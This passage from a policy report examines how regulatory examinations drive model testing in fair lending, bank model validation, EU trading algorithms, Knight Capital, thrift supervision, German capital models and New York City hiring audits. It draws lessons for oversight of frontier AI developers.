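One vendor told Black and colleagues that nobody does the work out of kindness: "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer at a lender said the firm worried more about regulators than about lawsuits because it went through examinations "all the time". The lawyer said the firm searched for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) and documented its searches "probably more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation risk.

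This fits the testing inequality, in which a modest penalty can be enough if someone is likely to notice a missing test. An examiner asks for the test results, while an applicant may never learn that a model had a flaw, let alone sue over it. Enforcement still adds pressure. Another lawyer recalled that whenever a different company's settlement became public, the fair lending team used it to argue for higher standards inside the firm.

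Black and colleagues conclude that examinations influenced specific fair lending work more than private lawsuits did. They quote only one participant who compares the two directly, the lawyer who wanted to avoid an unpleasant examination. Others spoke of regulation or legal risk in general, which could include lawsuits. The interviews strongly support the claim that outside pressure drives testing, but give weaker support to the claim that examinations matter more than litigation.

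Examiners' expectations can also limit what lenders test. ECOA protects people on many grounds, including age, religion and marital status, but one engineer said that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex. Firms had little interest in working out how to test for the other grounds because regulators seemed satisfied.

### Employment law waits for complaints

Like lenders, employers use algorithms to make decisions about people, and US law forbids them to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, relies on complaints instead of routine examinations. After investigating a complaint, the EEOC either sues the employer or gives the person who complained permission to sue.

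Few rejected job applicants could write a useful complaint about a model, because they may not know that the employer used one and cannot see its results for other applicants. Borrowers have the same problem, but a bank examiner can request the records without waiting for a borrower to complain.

The contrast between lenders and employers is informative because the laws covering them otherwise have much in common. Both prohibit disparate impact and let victims sue. Employers even received guidance about alternatives much earlier than lenders did. In 1978, the EEOC and three other agencies stated that an employer justifying a selection test should make a reasonable search for alternatives with less adverse impact (Black et al., 2024). If lenders nevertheless test more than employers do, examinations are a plausible reason. But the 2026 study did not measure how often employers test their hiring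 models, so it can't show how large the difference is.

One vendor that compared lending with insurance reported seeing no regular testing or mitigation of bias in insurance, and thought insurers would do neither unless required to. US states supervise insurers too, so if the vendor is right, supervision leads to testing only when supervisors ask about the tests.

### How a tested model can stay unfair

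The business side, which has the final say over release, usually also decides how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Staff responsible for accuracy and staff responsible for fairness often argue over this limit case by case, and one participant called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". One lawyer did not think banks were expected to make unprofitable decisions.

A former regulator had seen several companies that tolerated no loss of performance to reduce discrimination and justified this by their interest in profit. One vendor reported modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% over time before retraining it, yet refuse to accept a smaller loss to make it less discriminatory.

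Even when an outside monitor finds fairer models, a lender can reject them as less accurate. Upstart, which uses machine learning to approve loans, voluntarily accepted an independent monitor, who found that the company's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs, varied the training settings and found several fairer models that performed as well as the original, within the uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that these alternatives would make its model unacceptably less accurate and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The search took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

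The separation between builders and testers also forces builders who are not allowed to see the test results to guess what to change. The legal fear behind the separation leads many lenders to avoid the debiasing methods that researchers consider most effective, because those methods use race data. One engineer who wanted to design fairness into models from the start left the company partly because the fair lending team was so reluctant to cooperate.

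Several firms have found partial solutions. One firm gives its modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times might be able to work out the hidden data. Another firm trains many models without race data and uses that data only to choose among the finished models. Its lawyers and compliance staff accepted this procedure.

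Vague guidance contributed to both the good and the bad practices. The agencies never specified which measure to use or how much performance a lender should give up. The interagency manual does not ask examiners to plan their work around disparate impact. Lenders first heard that the CFPB expected rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives when Patrice Ficklin, the agency's head of fair lending, mentioned them on a conference panel, according to NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice*. *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, dates the first statement through an official channel to a later comment letter.

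Some firms used this freedom to experiment, and one engineer reported that a newer machine-learning method reduced bias far more than drop-one analysis. A fixed list of approved methods might have prevented its use. Other firms did as little as they could. One participant described a large gap between showing the regulator that a firm was trying and wanting to find a better model. When firms only wanted to show that they were trying, their search mainly produced a justification memo.

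Some models were not statistically tested. One firm saw little value in testing models built on ordinary credit data and was confident it could defend them as common practice. Examinations had evidently not persuaded this firm that it needed to test every model.

### What examiners found when they looked

In 2023, CFPB examiners checked whether credit card lenders had searched for less discriminatory alternatives to their models, according to the bureau's report in the Federal Register (2024). The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that, in recent examinations, examiners found worse approval and pricing results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They also found that the lenders' credit models contributed to some of these gaps and that the lenders had not searched adequately for alternatives.

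The examiners then ran their own searches for alternative models with free, publicly available debiasing software, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. They directed the lenders to test for gaps, document the business need behind each model, and search for alternatives with methods suited to the model's complexity. The lenders began to set up these processes.

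Examiners found different problems at car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before adding them. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring how much it helped or looking for a less discriminatory substitute. Drop-one analysis would be slow for models this large and would probably achieve little. The examiners ordered a review of the inputs and the models, and were still assessing the lenders' proposed new policies when the CFPB published its findings in January 2025.

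These findings qualify the interviews. Years of supervision had not made these lenders search well for fairer models, even though better tools were freely available. But the lenders began to change their procedures once examiners showed that such models seemed possible. Unlike Upstart's monitor, the examiners could order a new search, and in these cases they tested the models themselves rather than only reading the lenders' accounts of their own tests.

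The order also came after the lenders had started using the models, so any effect on testing before release would appear in the next generation. The CFPB did not disclose how many lenders or models it examined or how far the gaps narrowed, and it has an interest in presenting its own work as effective.

### Did the examinations cause the testing?

The study has no control group. A convincing test would compare similar lenders under the same law, some facing regular examinations and others not. Black and colleagues instead compare lenders with companies in earlier studies, many of them technology firms. Lenders differ from those companies in other ways too. Mortgage lenders must publish data on individual loans, which regulators and plaintiffs can search for signs of discrimination. Lenders also learn whether their borrowers repay, which gives them a clear measure for comparing alternative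 models. Either difference could encourage lenders to test their models even without examinations.

The researchers also looked for participants with experience of testing models for discrimination, who are more likely to work at firms that do such testing. The finding that every lender in the sample had a fair lending unit is therefore weaker evidence about lenders in general. The researchers interviewed no state regulators and nobody from smaller financial institutions, which may have fewer specialists.

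Participants may also have misjudged or misrepresented their firms' motives. Fair lending staff have a reason to emphasise the influence of examiners, because fear of an examination is one of their best arguments in disputes with the business side. Participants' criticisms of their own firms are more credible, because a lawyer gains little by revealing that models go untested, as does an engineer by calling the company's method obsolete.

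The researchers' question list for engineers asks how many times they had seen a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) replace an original model, but the paper doesn't report the answers as a tally. It also doesn't measure whether gaps in approvals narrowed at the firms that searched for LDAs. The paper is therefore much better evidence that supervised lenders run tests than that the tests change the models those lenders use.

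Examination records could help answer these questions, but they are confidential. The CFPB argued in the Federal Register that confidentiality encourages lenders to speak candidly with their supervisors. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a lender began testing before or after an examiner first asked about it.

Finally, the interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements ECOA, a change that took effect in July 2026. The participants described firms that still expected examiners to ask about disparate impact. The form in the CFPB's *ECOA Baseline Review* (2026) no longer mentions it, but examiners must still record whether a lender tests its models for fair lending problems and what the latest test found.

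## What does the rest of financial regulation show about required testing?

Many lenders test their models even though no written rule requires it. In other parts of finance, regulators have specified what firms should test and when. Economists have compared similar firms, or similar loans, under different supervision, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than interviews.

| Rules | What the firm checks | When | Who runs the check | Who oversees it |
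|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models (2026 version) | Whether a model's design is sound and its predictions match events | Generally before first use, then during use | Experts independent enough to be objective | Bank examiners, with no criticism for ignoring the guidance alone |
| EU rules on trading algorithms | Whether an algorithm behaves as intended, works with the exchange's systems and copes with market stress | Before deployment and each substantial update, with stress tests every year | The trading firm | Its internal auditors and senior managers, then national regulators |
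| US market access rule | Whether a broker's controls stop mistaken or oversized orders | Regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | The broker | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| German rules on banks' capital models | Whether a model measures the risk of default reliably | Before the model may set capital, then every year | The bank | The banking supervisor, which must approve the model |

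### Validating a bank's models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that staff misuse them. It asked banks to validate their models, compare predictions with results, and subject models to "effective challenge". According to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026), many insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms outside its scope also built their procedures around it, because nothing else was as concrete.

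Federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, which it defines as critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed, but many fair lending teams lack that standing.

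Validation begins with the model's design, including its assumptions and data. Reviewers then compare the model's predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 6% did, the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The bank keeps monitoring the model during use, because it can perform worse when customers or markets change. Under the new guidance, validation "generally" comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before then if it tells users about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limiting its reliance on the model.

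The agencies also narrowed the guidance. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion, according to RiskTemplate. They state that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that skips validation therefore risks a penalty only if the omission contributes to such a violation or practice. It is too early to know whether banks will validate less as a result.

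The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's credit model but not a chatbot built on a frontier model, so the bank must decide for itself how to control the chatbot. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*.

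Outcomes analysis suits models that make the same kind of prediction thousands of times and whose predictions can soon be checked, such as AI systems that score loan applicants or flag fraud. It doesn't suit a test of whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, because there is no stream of past attacks to check the test against. The guidance also describes model risk in terms of financial consequences, such as losses, reporting errors and bad decisions at the bank. A model could therefore pass validation under this guidance and still seriously harm people outside the bank.

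### Testing trading algorithms in the EU

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, therefore requires firms to control their algorithms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how firms must test them.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that executes orders, it must have a clear method for developing and testing the algorithm. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading. It may use an exchange's or vendor's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing and for any changes the algorithm needs. Someone designated by the firm's senior management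 then authorises the deployment, and no outside approval is required.

A separate conformance test checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers, and that it processes the exchange's data correctly. The firm repeats this test before each material update and when the exchange materially changes its own systems.

The Commission also required safeguards in case testing missed a problem. Before deployment, the firm must limit the number of orders the algorithm can send, their price and value, the positions it can build up, and the number of instruments and exchanges it can trade on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Each year it must test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Its risk staff write a validation report, which internal auditors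 review and senior managers approve, and the firm must fix any deficiencies identified in the report.

National regulators supervise all this, but unevenly. A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the national regulators to review firms' controls on outgoing orders in 2024. In a later briefing for those regulators, ESMA (2026) listed testing frameworks among the areas where supervisory practices had diverged. Even within a single market, supervisors can evidently interpret the same written duty to test differently.

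The conformance test has little in common with tests of frontier models, because an exchange publishes how its system works and the algorithm is either compatible with it or not. The duty to rule out "unintended" behaviour is closer, because the firm must imagine failures that no specification lists, and two competent firms could search for them with very different thoroughness. The deployment limits would be easier to apply to AI. A developer could restrict how many people use a new model, or which tools it can operate, until there is evidence from real use.

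### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. US regulators had adopted the market access rule in 2010 to prevent events like Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012. The rule requires brokers to keep controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must regularly review whether the controls work, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

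The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in the system that sent orders to exchanges. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

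When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders when it should have. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Before trading began, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

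Testing the new code by itself might not have prevented the loss, since that code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Knight would have had to retest the old code after changing it, or check all eight servers after the installation. An automatic limit could also have reduced the loss. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model and then release it with different tools, instructions or safeguards, because the test may not have covered the whole system that the public uses.

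In the first case under the market access rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, when they should have considered how the order system might malfunction. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was also defective. Knight carried out reviews but searched poorly for faults, much as the lenders did in the searches that ended in a justification memo.

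The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Some other traders got worse prices because of the error, but Knight bore a very large part of the harm, so by the testing inequality it should have had ample reason to test. But the inequality assumes that a developer knows roughly how likely a fault is, and Knight apparently gave no thought to this one. Making developers pay for harm does little about dangers they have not considered, and an outside inspector may help simply by asking about them.

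### The rule that US regulators abandoned

Knight's loss and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US markets plunged, also prompted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, to consider stricter rules. In 2013 it asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015 and revised it in 2016.

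The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have made some trading firms register with the agency even though they held no customers' money. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it would also have made them hand over their source code without a subpoena, and required firms and exchanges to adopt specific risk controls. The proposal met "widespread industry opposition", according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*.

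In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Reg AT. Their chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected to the registration requirement and to giving the regulator source code on request. He also considered the rule too prescriptive because it would have locked in particular controls that technology would make outdated, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020). The commissioners instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges to apply. The industry body FIA reported that the proposal drew on extensive discussions with FIA members and other market participants (FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020)).

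Tarbert's worry about outdated controls applies more strongly to AI. If a legislature had made AISI's hacking challenges of early 2025 the legally required test, it would soon have needed harder ones. The EU's stress test partly avoids this problem because the required volume rises with the firm's own trading.

The objection to sharing source code would be harder to accommodate. A frontier developer's model is at least as valuable a secret as a trading firm's code, but an inspector without access to the model has to rely largely on the developer's account. Regulation AT failed partly because of this objection, even though two market failures had shown the danger.

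### What thrifts did when their supervisors left

Supervisors pay most attention to the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison of banks could make supervision look like the cause of the risk. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) avoids this problem by studying an office move unrelated to the banks' condition.

In the early 1980s, regional offices supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In September 1983 the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, which had better air connections. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to divide almost 500 thrifts between them. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of those that remained lasted only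 part of a day.

The rules for federally chartered thrifts were the same nationwide and did not change with the move, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare changes in these thrifts' behaviour in the affected district with changes elsewhere. They measured risk mainly by the share of assets in commercial property, land and construction loans, and certain subsidiaries. Congress had only recently given thrifts more freedom to make such investments, and few managers had experience with them.

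After the move, this share rose on average by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district, and by the end of 1985 the difference exceeded 7 points. The affected thrifts also grew 15–21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, improved slightly relative to assets. But once Kandrac and Schlusche removed items such as goodwill, which thrifts could use to inflate the figure, the ratio was about one point lower than it would otherwise have been.

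In early 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, but much of the damage was already done. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the relationship between risky assets and failure was the same in the affected district as in others.

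Kandrac and Schlusche also find the effect when they compare thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri. Oil mattered little in either state, so this is evidence against the most obvious rival explanation, the oil economy of Texas and Louisiana. Commercial banks in the affected district had a different supervisor and showed no similar increase in risk. Together with the timing of the rise and its end, these checks are strong evidence that the loss of supervision caused thrifts to take more risk.

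Other research also links closer supervision to less risk-taking. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks receiving more supervisory attention held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) found that banks borrowed more, relative to their own funds, after a nearby supervisory office closed, especially where the closure lengthened the supervisors' drive. Stricter supervision need not reduce useful activity. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz) found that banks formerly overseen by the US thrift supervisor increased small business lending by roughly 10% after a stricter regime replaced it.

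These studies show that supervision can restrain what firms do, which supports the lenders' claim that fear of examinations affected their work. But none of them measured whether banks tested anything, so they do not show that an AI inspector would lead to better tests.

Deposit insurance meant that much of the loss from a thrift's failed gamble fell on others, as it would after a disaster caused by a frontier developer's AI. But supervisors of thrifts could watch a simple warning sign, the share of money in risky property loans, years before most of the failures. AI has no equally accepted warning sign.

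The kind of inspection may matter too. At the time, thrift examiners checked financial records for technical compliance and had no authority to question what a loan was worth. The field supervisors could judge the quality of loans and managers and press a thrift's board to make changes. Both kinds of oversight shrank after the move, so the study cannot separate their effects. Inspectors who could only check an AI company's paperwork may not have the same influence.

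### When the test result sets the firm's costs

Banks' capital models are a harder case for advocates of required testing, because the banks did test and the supervisor did check. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the traditional rules, an unsecured company loan of €100 usually required €8 of capital. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned this into a capital requirement, which was lower for lower estimates. At an estimate of 0.38%, the same loan required only about €5.20.

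In Germany, a bank needed its supervisor's approval for a risk model. It had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. The supervisor examined the model and delayed approval if the results were unsatisfactory. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its predictions did not match actual defaults.

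*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate the approved models were, using records from 1,603 German banks, of which 45 large ones adopted the new approach. The supervisor approved models one portfolio at a time, so these banks' own estimates determined capital requirements for some of their loans but not yet for others.

This let Behn and colleagues compare banks' estimates for the same company. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and each estimates the chance that it will default within a year. At the first bank, the estimate sets the capital requirement. At the second, it has no effect on capital because the loan's portfolio is still awaiting approval. Behn and colleagues found that for the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22–29% lower where it determined capital.

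The wider figures for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern. Banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% for loans where their estimates determined the capital required, compared with 2.6% for other loans, but the first group actually defaulted more often. The gap between predicted and actual defaults was proportionally largest among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, where the average prediction was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. If the formula had used actual default rates, each €100 of unsecured lending in that quarter would have required €6.10 of capital instead of €1.90. Across all these loans, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

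The understatement fits the banks' incentives, though honest error could explain some of it. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. Understatement was also greatest where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risk. This last evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

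The banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their numbers, since estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system. Understatement was worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, depended on judgement. Behn and colleagues suggest that once a bad impression of a borrower meant the bank had to hold more capital, banks had less reason to record it. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to influence it.

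The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. But a model can rank every borrower correctly and still understate the risk of all of them, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have found little wrong. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could examine closely. Thrift supervisors had an easier task because they could look at the loans themselves. Inspection restrains behaviour that inspectors can observe, but a firm that designs its own test can shift the problem into parts of the test that they can't observe.

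Many frontier developers are in a position similar to the German banks'. They choose the tests for dangerous abilities, run them and decide whether the results call for expensive safeguards or a delay. They also have more freedom than the banks had, because there is no agreed formula or pass mark. A developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tasks, giving the model less computing power or spending less time trying to draw out the abilities. Lenders have less room to do this when they test for discrimination, because the basic measures are widely accepted, though each lender still decides how large a gap is too large.

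Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, and note that later international rules moved in that direction. Outside checks may also help. In their data, banks understated risk less for the very few companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because the supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. For AI, the equivalent would be a second test by someone who neither chose the developer's methods nor gains from the result.

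Either remedy would be harder to apply to frontier models. A simple rule needs a measure that people accept, and an outside test needs one that can be compared with the developer's. Behn and colleagues could detect the understatement because default within a year is a clear outcome and they had tens of thousands of loans to count. If an AI developer's tests understated a rare danger, the error could go unnoticed for years, and the first event to reveal it might be the disaster the tests were meant to prevent.

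## What happens to testing when nobody inspects?

Lenders told Black and colleagues that they tested their models largely because a regulator would ask. Since 2025, federal agencies have dropped disparate impact from their examinations, which may now show whether lenders keep testing when regulators stop asking. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its officials have seldom checked whether employers obtain them.

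### How federal agencies dropped disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, the White House ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as the law allows, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The order could not amend the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Housing Act, but agencies could quickly change what their examiners looked for.

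In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that it would no longer consider disparate impact in examinations. In August the FDIC said it would look only at evidence of disparate treatment. Both agencies deleted disparate impact from their examination manuals, as Alix (2025) reported in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. The Federal Reserve had made no similar statement by early September.

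The CFPB went further and changed the regulation itself. On November 13, 2025, it proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. It received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the proposal. Opponents included some state attorneys general and members of Congress, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was largely unchanged from the proposal. The bureau published it on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that in nearly 50 years the regulator had never taken the position that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact liability.

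The old regulation let an examiner who found a gap in approval rates ask the lender to justify the model and explain why it had not adopted a fairer one. Under the new regulation, the gap matters to the CFPB only if it points to disparate treatment.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only words or images that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Advertising aimed at one group no longer counts as discouraging another, so lenders have less reason to test the models that determine who sees their advertisements. A third change restricts programmes in which for-profit lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups.

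Disparate treatment remains illegal. It includes using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race with the intent to favour or disadvantage a group, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026). Checking a model's inputs for such stand-ins therefore keeps more of its legal value than searching for a less discriminatory model. But if a lender finds that an input closely tracks race and keeps using it, a plaintiff might cite the record of that finding as evidence of intent, and a lender can avoid creating such a record by never checking.

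### What the rule leaves to the courts

The CFPB can change its own regulation, but courts decide what ECOA means. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the bureau.

The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed rescinding its own disparate impact rule, which was still in force in mid-June. The Supreme Court's decision would stand without that rule, but it requires a plaintiff to identify a specific policy and show that the policy caused the disparity. This is difficult for an outsider when the policy is a model with hundreds of inputs.

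Federal law therefore gives mortgage lenders more reason to keep testing than it gives car loan and credit card lenders, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans or credit cards. Yet the CFPB had reported serious weaknesses in those two markets only three months before the White House order.

### What lenders have done since

Most published comment on how lenders are responding comes from their advisers. Richard Andreano, a mortgage banking lawyer, told Alix that banks were largely keeping their fair lending policies. Mark Wuchte, a risk consultant, expected some banks to test less rigorously but most to continue. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability.

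Only Andreano's comment describes what banks were doing, and he spoke more than ten months before the CFPB's rule took effect. He also described policies, which a bank can leave in place while it cuts the staff who carry them out. Wuchte's comment is a forecast, and Mondaq's is advice. Lawyers and consultants earn fees from compliance work, so they have an interest in telling lenders that the danger remains.

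Their legal reasoning is nevertheless plausible. States can still act against lenders. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over its AI models. A New York law signed in December 2025 lets the state's attorney general pursue "unfair" and "abusive" practices that affect New Yorkers, even by companies based elsewhere. But a state that sues after suspecting a violation does not replace an examiner who routinely asks every lender for its latest test.

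Lenders may also expect federal examiners to return. Leslie Sowers, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, told Alix that examiners under the Biden administration had asked banks whether they tested their AI models and strongly recommended testing to those that did not. Examiners under a later administration could ask whether banks tested their models in the years in between.

The testing inequality gives a rough estimate of this prospect's effect. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be about 5.6 million to make testing worthwhile under routine checks. If a lender sees a 50% chance that routine inspectors will return and review past conduct, the necessary penalty doubles to about 11 million, still far below the 100 million needed with rare checks.

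This calculation assumes that the lender would suffer the full penalty years later, but the lender could argue that it had followed the regulation in force at the time. The next president does not take office until January 2029, three and a half years after the OCC changed its examinations. An executive deciding this year's budget may give little weight to an examination that a successor would have to face.

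Some mortgage lenders also answer to the companies that buy their loans. An article in National Mortgage Professional, written by a lawyer and labelled as attorney advertising, says the industry had spent six months building AI controls under frameworks from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two main buyers of US mortgages. These buyers could take over part of an examiner's role, because lenders need to sell their loans. But general AI controls need not include a search for less discriminatory models.

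American Banker's *Efforts to curb 'disparate impact' continue despite regulatory easing*, an opinion article, argues that the idea behind disparate impact continues to spread. Its main example is federal housing agencies' decision to allow mortgage lending to use newer credit scores, which can evaluate more borrowers. This shows that officials can still seek fairer methods without calling them a response to disparate impact, but it provides little evidence about whether lenders still test their own models.

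CFPB examiners must still record whether a lender tests its models, so lenders still have some reason to test them. But a lender could now report only a review for disparate treatment and skip the more expensive search for fairer models.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the department's guidance.

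An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The resulting "impact ratio" works like the adverse impact ratio in lending. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The law sets no pass mark. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer can comply by publishing that result, and can keep using the tool. But other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figure could help the federal employment agency or a rejected applicant bring a case. In the testing inequality, publication can make *D*, the legal cost of having a test record, very large.

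Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software could disagree about whether the law applies, depending on how they describe their decisions. An employer could also avoid the duty by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

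### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the required documents. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. They searched between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers then checked the documents the students found and, with help from Consumer Reports, asked employers about anything the search had missed.

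Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may not have used automated tools, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover theirs. Others may not have known about the law or may still have been looking for an auditor. An employer could also have commissioned an audit and withheld it, posted it where the students did not find it, or sent notices directly to applicants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of these employers broke the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

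The employers' replies did little to resolve the uncertainty. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply, so the law led it to drop the tools there rather than have them tested.

The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Four months is a short time for employers to find auditors in a new industry. The low count is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not monitor compliance with the law than that few employers had tested their tools.

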